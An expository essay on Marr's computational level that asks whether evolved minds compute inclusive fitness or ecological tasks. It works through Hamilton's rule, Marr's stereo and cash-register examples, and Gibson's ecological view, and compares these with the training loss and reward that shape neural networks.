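# Inclusive fitness, ecological tasks and training loss: what evolved minds and trained networks compute

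## Marr's levels, inclusive fitness and training loss

The neuroscientist David Marr (1945–1980) proposed explaining information-processing systems at three levels, the most abstract of which is the computational level. An account at this level states what a system computes and why that computation suits the system's task. Marr studied human vision and described its task as recovering the shapes and surfaces of things from images. He did not describe the task as reproductive success, although the eye was shaped by natural selection, which depends on who leaves descendants. Artificial neural networks are similarly shaped by an automatic procedure, which repeatedly adjusts them to lower a numerical score called the training loss. It is not obvious whether an account of what a network computes should mention that score.

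### Three levels of explanation

Marr (1982) held, in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision*, that fully understanding an information-processing device requires answers at three levels. The computational theory covers the goal of the computation, why that goal is appropriate, and the logic of the strategy that achieves it. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the device represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that turn one into the other. The level of hardware implementation covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

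*Theory Before the Test* (van Rooij and Baggio, 2021) explains the scheme using multiplication. At the top level, all correct multipliers are alike because they take a pair of whole numbers *a* and *b* to the product *ab*. One multiplier may use partial products, the method children learn at school, and another may use repeated addition. An observer could tell them apart by timing them, since repeated addition takes about twice as long for 24 × *N* as for 12 × *N*, while the time for partial products depends on the number of digits. Either method can run on paper or on transistors. Marr thought the levels were only loosely related, so some phenomena need explaining at only one or two of them. For example, the afterimage from staring at a light bulb is explained mainly by physical mechanism.

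At the top, or computational, level, Marr wanted separate arguments about what a device computes and why. His example was a cash register, which adds because addition is the operation that fits our rules for combining prices. Van Rooij and Baggio define a computational-level theory more sparely, as a specification of the possible inputs, the possible outputs and the mapping between them. Under their definition, two theorists who agreed on every input and output of the visual system would have nothing left to dispute at this level. Under Marr's, they might still disagree about whether the mapping is appropriate for recovering surfaces or for leaving offspring. Theorists mainly use reproductive success to answer the "why", though some want it in the "what" as well.

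Marr described the task of vision as "to reliably derive properties of the world from images of it". This is an ecological task, meaning a problem that an organism's surroundings pose and that can be stated in terms of those surroundings. Marr's task can be stated in terms of surfaces, light and images, without mentioning descendants.

### Fitness and inclusive fitness

In the simplest evolutionary models, the fitness of an organism is the number of its offspring that reach adulthood. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, started from this count and noted that, with very few exceptions, the models that used it did not allow a trait to evolve if it harms its bearer on average. Yet a bird that gives an alarm call probably makes itself a little more visible to the predator, and other birds get most of the benefit.

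Hamilton's answer rests on relatives carrying copies of the same genes. The coefficient of relatedness, *r*, measures the expected share of one individual's genes that another also carries through common ancestry. It is 1 for clones, 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. The value for full siblings is 1/2 because each gene copy in one sibling came from a parent who had a one-half chance of passing the same copy to the other. A gene that leads its bearer to help a sister can therefore spread through the sister's children.

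The condition under which it does so is Hamilton's rule:

*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper loses and *b* the number the relative gains. As Hamilton (1964) put it in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, a relative must gain more than 1/*r* units of fitness for every unit the altruist loses.

If a bird gives up one offspring of its own (*c* = 1) so that a full sibling (*r* = 1/2) can raise three more (*b* = 3), then *rb* is 1.5. This exceeds *c*, so a gene for this kind of help spreads. Counting gene copies gives the same result. Each offspring inherits a given copy from its parent with probability 1/2, so the helper forgoes half a copy on average. The sibling carries the copy with probability 1/2 and passes it to each of the three extra young with probability 1/2, which adds 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 copies on average. Selection would work against the same act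 if it helped a half-sibling (*rb* = 0.75) or a first cousin (*rb* = 0.375).

Inclusive fitness is the matching quantity for a single organism. Hamilton described it as the organism's personal fitness without the effects of others' help or harm, plus the organism's own effects on the fitness of others, each multiplied by *r*. If both siblings in the example would have raised two young without the help, the helper now raises one and its sibling raises five. The helper's inclusive fitness is 1 + 1/2 × 3 = 2.5, compared with 2 if it had not helped. The sibling's inclusive fitness stays at 2 because the three extra young are counted in the helper's and would otherwise be counted twice.

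In *The inclusive fitness controversy*, Birch (2017) distinguishes three ideas that biologists often confuse. Kin selection is a process in nature, Hamilton's rule is a statement about a population, and inclusive fitness is a property of an individual, defined by what that individual causes. Inclusive fitness makes sense only if effects on reproduction are additive, which is one reason biologists still argue over whether selection maximises it.

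Field biologists have put measured values into the rule. *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* reports on a small bird species in which some adults help at others' nests. Helping lowered the helper's own survival rate by 0.23, a loss the study converts to 0.0287 "genetic equivalents". A helper also raised the rate at which chicks joined the breeding population by 0.062. With an average brood of 8.9 chicks, 53% of them male, that comes to about 0.29 extra male recruits per brood. The helpers' average relatedness to the brood was only 0.16, which gives a benefit of 0.16 × 0.29, or about 0.047. That exceeds the loss of 0.0287 even without the smaller benefit to the father's later broods, so the rule holds for these birds by a modest margin.

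In this example, the terms of the rule also take a long time to acquire values. Whether helpers survive and chicks are recruited becomes known only in later seasons, and an organism's lifetime total only when it has stopped reproducing. Hamilton noted that effects on nephews and grandchildren appear only after one or more generations. The selection that produced a present-day trait acted on ancestors, under the conditions in which they lived. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* observes that a behaviour's current function may differ from the one it had in the environment where it first arose.

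### Why a trait spread and how it works

A statement about fitness answers only one kind of question about an organism. In *Cause and Effect in Biology*, Mayr (1961) divided biology along this line, between functional biologists, who ask how a joint, organ or molecule operates, and evolutionary biologists, who ask "Why?". He warned that "why" can mean either the historical "how come?" or the purposive "what for?", and said he meant the historical question.

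Mayr's example was a warbler that left his summer place in New Hampshire on the night of 25 August. One cause was ecological: the bird eats insects and would have starved there in winter. Another was the genetic constitution its species had evolved, which made it respond to the right stimuli. Both are ultimate causes. The Philosophers' Magazine's *The Proximate–Ultimate Distinction and Evolutionary Developmental biology* quotes Mayr's definition of these as causes with a history, which natural selection has built into the organism over many thousands of generations. Proximate causes, such as the bird's physiological response to shorter days, operate in its own body and surroundings.

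*Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* concludes from this division that, for Mayr, the warbler need not have fitness or reproduction as a goal for biologists to explain its flight. Its ancestors flew south and left more young, and the bird inherited machinery that makes it fly south. One can accept this whole evolutionary explanation even if nothing in the machinery refers to reproduction.

Two years after Mayr, the ethologist Niko Tinbergen made a finer division. *Tinbergen's four questions* (Nesse, 2018) presents it as a table of two proximate and two evolutionary questions. For fever, the proximate questions are how the body detects infection and raises its temperature, and how that mechanism develops in the individual. The evolutionary questions are how the mechanism evolved from earlier forms and what advantage the capacity for fever gives. Taborsky (2014) credits the four questions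 with guiding behavioural biologists for five decades, but thinks this was partly because readers misunderstood the purpose of Tinbergen's article.

Biologists have attacked Mayr's division as too clean. In *Cause and effect in biology revisited*, Laland and colleagues (2011) asked whether it was still useful, given current disputes over development, cooperation and the ways organisms alter their own environments. But *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity* finds that critics and defenders agreed the two kinds of explanation are still worth keeping separate. That distinction is enough to rule out inferring "this mechanism computes reproduction" directly from "selection for reproduction produced this mechanism", because the premise is about the mechanism's history and the conclusion is about how it operates.

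It is less clear where Marr's own "why" belongs. It seems closer to the "what for?" that Mayr set aside than to a historical "how come?", because a person can show that addition is the right way to combine prices without knowing who built the first cash register. For an engineered device, the designer's purpose answers the question. An organism has no designer, and selection is the obvious place to look for a substitute, so fitness becomes an alternative to the ecological task in the computational theory.

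### Weights, loss and reward

An artificial neural network is a large collection of simple units joined by connections with numerical strengths, called weights. A large language model, the kind of network behind chat assistants, has billions of weights (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025, *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*). Once the weights are fixed, they determine the network's response to every possible input, including inputs that nobody used in training. This complete mapping from inputs to responses is the network's learned function. For a language model, each response is a set of probabilities, from which a program may then draw at random.

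Training begins with arbitrary weights and improves them in small steps. Write θ for the list of all the weights and *L* for the training loss, a number that is high when the network's outputs on the training data are bad. The gradient ∇*L* gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Gradient descent moves every weight the opposite way:

θ ← θ − η∇*L*

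The learning rate η, a small positive number, sets the length of each step. In practice, the procedure estimates the gradient on a small batch of data, updates the weights, and repeats this a very large number of times.

For language models, the main loss comes from next-token prediction. A token is a word or part of a word. The network receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss at that position is −log *p* (natural logarithm), where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 1 gives 0.

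A toy network with a single weight, θ, illustrates the update. If the network gives the right token a probability of *p* = 1/(1 + e^−θ), the gradient of the loss is *p* − 1. When θ = −1.10, *p* is 0.25 and the gradient is −0.75. With η = 1, the update raises θ to −0.35, which raises *p* to 0.41 and lowers the loss from 1.39 to 0.88. A second step raises *p* to 0.56 and lowers the loss to 0.58.

The loss usually cannot fall to zero over a large body of text, because the same words may continue in several ways. If two tokens each follow a passage half the time, a network does best by giving each a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69. A network reaches the lowest average loss when its probabilities match the frequencies in the training distribution, which is the range of inputs it trains on and how often each occurs. The loss does not directly constrain what the network does with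 inputs outside that range.

Developers call this first and longest stage pretraining. Reinforcement learning usually comes later and uses a different signal. The network now produces an answer of its own, and a program, a person or another network scores it. A program might check whether a piece of code passes its tests; a second network might estimate how much human raters would like a reply. The score is the reward, *R*. In the simplest method the update is

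θ ← θ + η*R*∇log π(answer)

where π(answer) is the probability that the network gave to the answer it produced. An answer with a reward of 1 becomes more likely, and one with a reward of 0 leaves the weights as they were. Developers commonly subtract an average reward first, so that answers below the average become less likely. In pretraining the text itself supplies the correct token at every position. A reward says only how good an answer was, and a single number may have to serve for thousands of tokens.

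Inclusive fitness, training loss and reward are all selection criteria, meaning quantities by which a shaping process keeps or changes a system. The system need not receive any of them as input. The training program computes the loss outside the network and uses it to alter the weights, and a reward usually stays outside in the same way. The processes differ in how they produce changes. Gradient descent uses a formula written by engineers to compute a separate correction for every weight, thousands of times in a training run. Under natural selection, variants arise by mutation and recombination, and some leave more copies than others, without any computed correction.

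### Fitness, loss or task

Ku and colleagues apply Marr's levels to language models and place the training objective, next-token prediction, at the computational level. They do so because people defined this objective explicitly and so understand it better than any other part of the system, which lets them reason from it to behaviour they understand less well. They compare this to evolutionary biology, where the principles of aerodynamics help to explain how birds fly. The comparison is not quite parallel, because staying in the air is an ecological task, whereas next-token loss is a selection criterion. The bird's selection criterion is inclusive fitness, so a strict parallel would need either inclusive fitness at the computational level for the bird or something other than the loss at that level for the network.

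For evolved minds, the question is whether the computational level should name inclusive fitness or an ecological task, such as recovering surfaces from images. For trained networks, it could name the loss or reward that shaped the weights, the learned function, or, as Marr did for vision, a task, in this case one posed by the training data. The learned function specifies exactly what the network computes but doesn't explain why it computes it. Anyone who names a task must also explain how to tell which task the data pose.

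## The task Marr assigned to vision, and his reasons

Marr's demand for a "why" grew out of disappointment with brain research. By the early 1970s physiologists had been recording from single nerve cells for decades, and one group had found cells in the temporal cortex that seemed to respond to the sight of a hand. *The Philosophy and the Approach* recounts that researchers learned such cells existed, but not why a brain would have them or how to build one from simpler cells. Marr had the same difficulty with his own theory of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in learning movements. Even if the theory was correct, it gave little help to anyone trying to program a mechanical arm. He concluded that researchers also needed to analyze the problem itself, separately from the cells or programs that solve it.

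### The cash register

For the cash register, his small example of such an analysis, Marr (1982), in *Vision*, spelled out the rules about prices that call for addition and not, for instance, multiplication. There are four, and shoppers already accept them:

1. Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing together with an item costs the same as buying the item.
2. The order in which the goods reach the cashier makes no difference to the total.
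3. Sorting the goods into two piles and paying for each pile separately makes no difference to the total.
4. Buying an item and then returning it for a refund costs nothing overall.

Mathematicians know these as the rules for zero, commutativity, associativity and inverses. Marr held that they define addition, but as algebra alone they are not quite enough. The operation that takes *a* and *b* to the cube root of *a*³ + *b*³ also obeys all four, and it would give a total of about 4.50 for items priced at 3 and 4. The third rule excludes this operation only when we read it as a rule about shopping. A customer who pays for the two items separately hands over 3 and then 4, which makes 7, so the bill for both together must also be 7.

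The shop's profit isn't part of any of the rules. A register that multiplied prices would charge 12 for the same two items and earn more on the sale, but the bill would be wrong. Profit explains why the shop owns a register and why the owner would replace one that undercharged. It can also change the task, as when the owner introduces a three-for-two offer to earn money. A customer who splits three jars into two piles then pays more than if they were rung up together, so the third rule fails and plain addition is no longer correct. The terms of the offer, rather than the owner's reason for making it, specify what the register must now compute.

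If fitness is to an organism what profit is to the shop, it influences which tasks the organism has and which mechanisms last, but it is not part of what the mechanisms compute. Marr did not draw this parallel himself, and it fails in one respect. Shoppers and cashiers agree on the rules of billing before anyone builds a register, but nobody set rules for the eye, so a theorist of vision has to identify the task some other way.

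### Tasks for a fly and for a person

Marr began with what different animals use vision for. Pigeons use it to navigate, fly and look for food. One kind of jumping spider has a retina made of two diagonal strips arranged in a V. If the spider sees a red V on the back of an object in front of it, it has found a mate. If not, the object may be food. Because animals use vision in such varied ways, Marr thought it inconceivable that all seeing animals have the same representations.

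His fullest example is the housefly. Werner Reichardt's group in Tübingen had spent 14 years working out how vision controls its flight, and had found about five independent, inflexible systems. They are very fast, with only 21 milliseconds between a visual stimulus and a change in the fly's turning force. One controls landing. If the visual field expands quickly enough, as it does when a surface looms, the fly lands towards the centre of the expansion, turning upside down first if that centre is above it. The power to its wings cuts out when its feet touch the surface and returns when it jumps.

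Another system steers the fly towards small moving objects. Its visual input, *R*, depends on the angle ψ at which the target lies in the visual field and on the target's angular velocity, ψ̇:

*R* = *D*(ψ) − *r*(ψ)ψ̇

The function *D* takes equal and opposite values for targets at equal angles to the left and right, which keeps the target centred. The function *r* is nearly constant, so the second term is roughly proportional to the angular velocity. The equation does not include the target's distance or true size. Its fixed parameters let the pursuer intercept another fly a few inches away, but they do not suit an elephant 100 yards away, even though a six-metre elephant at that distance and a seven-millimetre fly at ten centimetres each span about 4 degrees of the visual field. Marr thought it extremely unlikely that the fly has any explicit representation of surfaces.

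Flies use this system to chase mates, so its task is about as closely tied to reproduction as a visual task can be. But the equation has terms for an angle and an angular velocity and none for offspring. A biologist who explained the chase by mating success would still need the equation to describe what the fly computes.

Human vision has no single use of this kind. *Representing Visual Information* (Marr, 1977) had described vision in general as producing from images a description that is useful to the viewer and free of irrelevant information. Marr could have used the word "useful" to bring survival and reproduction into the theory. In *Vision* he repeated the definition, called the requirement "rather nebulous", and looked for something more definite, which he found in clinical neurology.

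In October 1973 the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington lectured at MIT on patients with damage to the parietal lobes, towards the top and back of the brain. Those with damage on the right side could recognise a common object from a conventional view, such as a water pail seen from the side, and knew its name, use and rough weight. They failed to recognise the pail from above, and vehemently denied that it could be a pail. Patients with damage on the left side often had no language and could neither name an object nor state its purpose, but they could convey that they had grasped its shape, even from an unconventional view.

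Marr concluded that the brain stores an object's shape separately from its use and purpose, and that vision alone can reveal the shape of an object the viewer does not recognise. The second conclusion went against the practice of computer-vision researchers, who believed that recognition needed every available kind of knowledge. One of their programs identified a black blob halfway up a picture of an office as a telephone, using the knowledge that desks have telephones on them and that telephones are black. Marr instead argued that the main task of human vision is to work out shape. He thought colour, brightness, texture and motion were secondary and could be added to a theory of shape later.

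Warrington's patients are good evidence that people can perceive a shape without knowing what the object is for. They are weaker evidence that the purpose of vision is to perceive shape, since the ability that survived the damage may be only one of several that the visual system provides. Marr also granted that people use other knowledge in ordinary life. He once correctly identified a brown blob quivering among his lettuces as a rabbit, although the visual information alone was inadequate.

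### From image to shape

An image records only the intensity of light at each point, which combines the effects of the geometry and reflectance of the visible surfaces, the illumination and the viewpoint. Marr thought that no visual system could derive a full description of shape from an image in one step, so he proposed three representations in sequence.

The first, the primal sketch, makes explicit where intensity changes in the two-dimensional image and how those changes are arranged into edges, bars, blobs and groups. To find edges, the visual system blurs the image slightly and takes its second derivative. This operation is written ∇²*G* ∗ *I*, where *I* is the image, *G* a bell-shaped blur and ∇² the second derivative. The result passes through zero where intensity changes sharply, and this zero-crossing marks a possible edge.

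Next comes the 2½-D sketch, which gives the orientation and rough distance of each visible patch of surface relative to the viewer and marks where either changes abruptly. Because the sketch changes whenever the viewer moves, it is a poor basis for recognising objects. The last stage, the 3-D model, therefore describes a shape in coordinates fixed to the object. It starts from a few axes, like the sticks in a stick figure, and attaches volumes and surfaces to them. The 3-D model also offered a possible explanation for the failure to recognise the pail. From above, the pail's main axis points at the viewer and almost disappears from the image, so a patient who needs that axis to identify the shape would fail.

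Marr had already explained in 1977 that the choice of early stages depends mostly on what can be computed from an image, while the choice of later stages can depend more on what recognition requires.

### Matching the images from two eyes

The theory of stereo vision shows in detail how Marr argued. The two eyes see an object in slightly different directions. The difference, called disparity, depends on how far away the object is, and the brain uses it to judge relative distance. But the brain must first work out which points in the left and right images come from the same point in the world.

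Suppose each eye sees a row of four identical dots. Any dot in the left image could match any dot in the right, which gives 16 possible pairs and 24 ways to give every dot exactly one partner. People see only the matching that pairs the dots in order, first with first and so on, which makes all four appear at about the same distance. The two images are also consistent with pairing the dots in reverse order, which would put them in a line receding from the viewer.

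Marr and his collaborator Tomaso Poggio found the missing information in two facts about the physical world. A point on a surface has only one position at any one time. Matter is also cohesive: it comes in separate objects, whose surfaces are mostly smooth compared with their distance from the viewer. These facts lead to three constraints on matching:

- **Compatibility.** Two items can match only if the same physical marking could have produced both. In a picture made of black dots, a black dot can match only a black dot.
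- **Uniqueness.** An item in one image matches at most one item in the other. The rare exceptions arise when two markings lie on a single line of sight for one eye and the other eye sees them apart.
- **Continuity.** Disparity varies smoothly almost everywhere. It jumps at the boundaries of objects, which take up only a small part of an image.

In the example, the pairing people see gives all four dots the same disparity. If the dots are one unit apart, the reverse pairing gives disparities of −3, −1, 1 and 3, so it fits continuity less well.

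Marr then made the stronger claim that a matching is physically correct if it satisfies the three constraints and the scene contains enough detail. He called this the fundamental assumption of stereopsis. He argued for it using a white surface scattered with black dots, which occupy a fraction ν of the positions. If we slide one image over the other by the correct disparity, every dot lands on its own counterpart, so matches fill a fraction ν of the positions. With a wrong disparity, dots coincide only by chance, and matches fill a fraction ν². At a density of 2%, a patch of 10,000 positions has about 200 matches at the correct disparity and about 4 at a wrong one. Continuity justifies counting over a whole patch, because neighbouring points share nearly the same disparity. Uniqueness then requires choosing one disparity at each point.

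Marr and Poggio based two algorithms on this same computational theory. The first is a network with one unit for every possible match. Units on the same line of sight inhibit each other, which enforces uniqueness, while nearby units of equal disparity excite each other, which favours continuity. The network worked on computer-generated dot patterns, but Marr and Poggio concluded from experiments on human perception that the brain does something else. Their second algorithm, from 1979, fitted the evidence better.

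Fitness plays no part in this theory. Its premises concern dots, lines of sight and the smoothness of surfaces, and its conclusion is that the matching is physically correct. This argument would still hold if misjudging depth had helped our ancestors leave more children, though it might no longer describe human vision. The theory also treats all errors alike, so a false match on patterned wallpaper is as wrong as one at the edge of a cliff. A theory based on fitness would weigh errors by their consequences, which the psychologists Donald Hoffman and Manish Singh criticise Marr for leaving out.

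### What Marr said about evolution

When Marr does discuss evolution, he uses it to explain why different animals compute different things. The fly relies on angles and angular velocities because these give it enough information to survive. It sometimes wastes energy chasing a falling leaf or a distant elephant, but it has enough to spare. Measuring true size and distance would take much more computation.

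Marr thought that visual systems had gradually evolved to represent increasingly objective aspects of the world. This gives animals more flexibility but requires a more complex analysis, which takes more time and a larger brain. He offered this trend as an observation and did not compare species to support it. If he was right, selection has influenced how much of the world an animal's vision represents.

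Marr's remark about herons illustrates this influence. A straight stick half under water looks bent to a person because human vision allows for changes in illumination but not for refraction. A heron catches fish that it first sees from above the surface, and Marr suggested that its visual system might correct for refraction. Light refracts in the same way for both species, but only the heron has lived by striking at things under water, so only its visual task would be likely to include the correction. The correction would have evolved because it increased fitness, but its form would depend on the laws of optics.

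Marr said that the information-processing task "solely" determines the computational theory, independently of algorithm and hardware. He qualified this in his last chapter, in reply to an imaginary sceptic. The exact equations for recovering shape from shading may be unreasonably hard for neurons to solve, and people are poor at the problem. They may rely on a "poor man's version" built on assumptions that are often false. In a case like this, the task alone does not determine which function the brain computes, because the time and energy an organism needs for the computation also matter.

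### What kind of "why"?

Philosophers have disagreed about what answering Marr's "why" requires. *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture* takes the "why" to be the problem that vision solves for the organism. In *Marr’s Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, Shagrir and Bechtel want something more exact, and they argue that three common readings neglect the relation between the function a system computes and the organism's environment. On the standard reading, a computational theory specifies what a system's inputs and outputs represent. Frances Egan thinks it specifies only a mathematical function. Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver treat it as an outline of a mechanism, with details to be added later.

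On their account, the "what" of stereo vision is a pairing function that satisfies uniqueness and continuity, and the "why" is that this function suits a world of mostly smooth surfaces. They imagine a world of spiky objects, where disparity changes almost everywhere. A brain that computed the same function there would no longer match the images correctly, although nothing inside it had changed. We can explain how the brain computes the function by looking at its neurons, but we have to look at its surroundings to explain why computing that function amounts to seeing depth.

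Rumana, in *Explaining Mechanism-Task Fit in Neuroscience*, accepts that something must explain why a mechanism suits its task, but thinks that Shagrir and Bechtel mostly describe this fit as an identity, meaning that the mechanism and the relation in the world have the same mathematical description. This confuses a task with one of its solutions. The task in edge detection is to mark physical edges. Taking zero-crossings of ∇²*G* ∗ *I* is one way to attempt it that takes little computation, but it misses rounded edges and responds to glare. Engineers now tend to use other methods for the same task. Rumana proposes instead that a mechanism fits a task when its properties satisfy the constraints on doing the task better than chance.

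Rumana's example is the barn owl, which can turn its head to within a degree or two of a sound in complete darkness. A sound from one side reaches the nearer ear first, and physiologists have expressed its direction in degrees as 0.38 times the delay in microseconds, minus 0.54. A delay of 50 microseconds indicates a source about 18 degrees to one side. Rumana argues that a simple device with two microphones and a motor could do this with two working parts, whereas the owl's mechanism has ten. She suggests, in an answer she calls speculative, that the owl needs the others because it must meet many demands at once. On her account, information about the sound must pass through a small cluster of neurons where it won't interfere with the rest, and the brain can compress it and expand it again only gradually.

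Rumana's account is better for the cases Marr discussed, because it allows an imperfect method to fit its task. It also allows for the organism's limits, such as those on inferring shape from shading. Neither account refers to offspring, but neither shows that selection favoured the mechanism for the task in question. In the owl experiments, researchers chose the task and trained the birds to do it, and any mechanism may satisfy the constraints of several tasks.

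Shagrir and Bechtel complain that Marr settled such matters with little empirical research, relying on general knowledge of the physical world. The criticism is partly fair for stereo vision, where the two constraints come from everyday facts about matter. It is less fair to his choice of tasks, which he based on years of laboratory work for the fly and on evidence from brain-damaged patients for people. Shagrir and Bechtel are more convincing when they say that research on a mechanism can change the description of its task. Neuroscientists have since found two main pathways beyond the first visual area of the cortex. One seems to help identify objects. In an influential proposal, David Milner and Melvyn Goodale argued that the other helps detect possibilities for action.

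### Surfaces or actions

If much of vision serves action directly, describing surfaces may be the wrong task. The psychologist James Gibson had made a similar argument before Marr. Marr thought Gibson had come closer to a computational theory than anyone else studying perception, but had badly underestimated how hard it is to detect surface properties.

Warren (2021) restates Gibson's case in *Information Is Where You Find It*. Textbooks commonly start from the premise that an image is ambiguous, because infinitely many scenes could have produced it, and conclude that the viewer must interpret it using prior knowledge. Warren objects that if the senses supply only ambiguous images, that knowledge could never have arisen. He argues that the function of vision is to guide behaviour in a species' niche, not to reconstruct the scene, and that for every property an animal successfully perceives,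 its surroundings must supply some pattern of stimulation that specifies that property.

Locomotion gives him a strong example. As an observer moves forward at speed *V*, the image of each stationary point streams away from the direction of travel. For a point at distance *d*, at an angle β from that direction, the rate of streaming is

β̇ = *V* sin β / *d*

Rearranging this gives *d*/*V* = sin β / β̇. The left-hand side is the time the observer would take to cover the distance *d*, and the right-hand side contains only quantities measurable at the eye. If a point 30 degrees to one side streams at 10 degrees per second, that time is about 2.9 seconds, whether the observer is a walker near a doorpost or a hawk far from a tree. An animal could therefore time its movements without working out its speed or any distance. Gibson proposed that, to pass through a gap, it only has to keep the centre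 of the streaming pattern inside the opening.

Whether the gap is wide enough also depends on the animal. Shagrir and Bechtel describe an experiment in which Warren and a colleague varied the width of doorways and showed that the pattern of light carried information about whether a person could walk straight through or would have to turn sideways. Gibson called such possibilities for action affordances. An affordance is more closely tied to the animal's needs than a door's width in centimetres is, but it is still an ecological property, and researchers can measure it without counting descendants.

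Warren's case of a weakly electric fish fits Marr's approach surprisingly well. The fish generates an electric field, and a nearby object casts a "shadow" on its skin. The shadow's width and strength vary with the object's size and distance, and its strength also varies with the object's material, so neither measure alone gives the distance. For most objects, however, the ratio of the shadow's steepest slope to its peak strength depends only on distance, and the choices of trained fish followed this ratio closely. Metal spheres are an exception. A sphere at 3 centimetres produces the same ratio as a cube at 4.5 centimetres, and the fish misjudged spheres by the predicted amount. Perfect metal spheres are rare where these fish live. The fish recovers an objective property, distance, by a method that works because of what its surroundings usually contain. Marr's stereo theory relies on smooth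 surfaces in the same way.

Computer scientists had a similar argument in the early 1990s. Advocates of "purposive" vision held that trying to reconstruct whole scenes was unproductive and impractical, and that researchers should design vision systems for particular tasks. Tarr and Black (1994), in *A Computational and Evolutionary Perspective on the Role of Representation in Vision*, replied that such designs are sometimes appropriate but cannot cover the wide range of things people do with vision. They appealed to the goals of vision in evolution and to recent success in using image sequences to recover optic flow, the streaming pattern that Gibson's followers emphasise.

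Their reply has the same basis as Marr's remark about flexibility. An animal with five fixed responses can have a separate mechanism for each, as the fly does. An animal that must walk, reach, throw, climb and recognise things, often in new situations, benefits from a single description that all these activities can use. This supports some general description of the surroundings, though not necessarily Marr's three stages. Marr also accepted that people have special-purpose mechanisms, such as those that make us blink at an approaching object, so the disagreement is partly over how much of human vision relies on them.

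According to *Optic Flow* (2021), researchers now widely accept that the primary function of perception is to let us act, as Gibson argued. This doesn't settle whether an animal must compute surfaces in order to act. *A topological solution to object segmentation and tracking* (2022) works within Gibson's framework and still recovers information about objects' surfaces from how the pattern of light differs between viewpoints. *A moving observer in a three-dimensional world* (2016) notes that animals retrieve objects that are out of view. Optic flow cannot guide an animal to an object it doesn't currently see, so the animal must store some representation of the object's location, though researchers have yet to establish what form it takes.

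## Do minds compute inclusive fitness?

Neither Marr nor Gibson's followers made reproduction part of the task of vision. There is a short argument that they should have, and it would apply to the rest of the mind as well:

1. A computational theory states the purpose of a system's design.
2. Natural selection is the only designer that minds have had.
3. Natural selection favours whatever raises inclusive fitness.
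4. Therefore, what a mind computes is inclusive fitness.

On a strong reading of the conclusion, something in the brain represents how each possible action would affect the spread of the organism's genes, and the organism picks the action that would spread them most. On a weak reading, the organism only behaves as if it did this. The weak reading is still a computational-level claim by van Rooij and Baggio's definition, because it specifies an output for every input.

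### What selection designed

"The purpose of a design" can mean what a thing does, like the cash register's adding, or the benefit that explains why it exists, like the shop's profit. Cosmides and Tooby (1987) make a similar distinction for digestion in *From Evolution to Behavior*. Our teeth, saliva, stomach acid and gut break food down into molecules the body can use. Selection gave us these parts because animals that digested well left more young.

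They also treat behaviour as an effect of machinery that processes information. A newborn herring gull pecks at a red spot on the end of its parent's beak, and the parent regurgitates food when it perceives the pecks. These two rules each link a perception to an action, and a robot with silicon circuits could follow them. The rules presumably spread because chicks that pecked got fed, but they can be stated completely without mentioning surviving chicks.

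The claim that selection is the only designer also needs qualifying. Selection is the only known process that builds complex inherited machinery, but learning and culture shape a mind too. *An Introduction to The Evolution of Mind* (Gangestad and Simpson, 2007) describes theorists who hold that ideas undergo their own selection as they pass from person to person. On this view, the belief that couples should use birth control can spread even though it lowers the fertility of those who hold it. Some inherited traits are also by-products of adaptations and did nothing for fitness themselves. A defender of the argument can restrict it to adaptations, but must still explain why a mechanism that selection kept for its effect on fitness should compute fitness.

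### Adaptation executors

The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides rejected that inference, writing that organisms "are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* also quotes their explanation that selection cannot tailor an individual's behaviour to the particular situation it is in. Selection can only make inherited machinery more or less common, according to how that machinery performed in the past.

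An organism that tried to maximise inclusive fitness would also have trouble getting the information it needed, because effects on relatives take so long to appear. A person who tried out foods to see which led to more grandchildren would get the result decades too late, and would have only one count of grandchildren from which to judge thousands of meals. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels point out in *Information, evolution and utility* (2006) that people could not learn even the link between particular nutrients and healthy births quickly enough to use it. Relatedness is no easier to observe, since an animal has only cues to who its kin are.

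What raises fitness also depends on the kind of decision. Energy content matters when choosing food but doesn't help in choosing a mate or avoiding a snake. The choices that raise fitness share no visible property, so a mechanism for maximising fitness in general would need criteria for each kind of decision. Tooby and Cosmides concluded in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Generation of Culture, Part I* (1989) that the mind consists largely of specialised mechanisms and that a general inclusive-fitness maximiser is "impossible even in principle".

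This is too strong. Anyone who knows some biology can aim to leave as many descendants as possible and roughly estimate how to do it. Samuelson and Swinkels show that, in their model, an agent with a complete understanding of the world would do best with that aim. The obstacle is that none of our ancestors had the necessary knowledge.

The anthropologist Donald Symons illustrated the difference with taste, as Gangestad and Simpson recount. People like sugar and fat, probably because their ancestors were often short of calories and did better if they sought out rich foods. Sweetness was a proxy for fitness while the preference evolved. It no longer is in countries where calories are cheap, but people there still like sweet things. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, remarked that nobody who set out to maximise inclusive fitness would eat a cookie unless they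 were starving. He compared the taste bud to a Phillips screwdriver, which does not reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw. LessWrong Wiki adds that if taste did track fitness, people on a diet rich in calories and poor in micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant.

A chess program looks for the best move by executing instructions that calculate a value for each position it considers and compare these values. There is no sign of a corresponding calculation in the liking for sugar, so the analogy with a chess program does not support the claim that organisms maximise fitness by executing adaptations. We could still say that the cookie-eater maximises the fitness that an ancestor would have expected from a cookie, but that description fits the facts only because we already know which foods people like and can choose the expectations to match.

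### Behaving as if fitness were the goal

Defenders of the weak reading in human behavioural ecology include the biologist Richard Alexander and the anthropologists William Irons, Paul Turke and Monique Borgerhoff Mulder. The field developed in the 1970s to explain why people in different societies eat, marry and raise children so differently. Researchers in the field work out which behaviour would most increase reproduction in a given place and compare it with what people do there.

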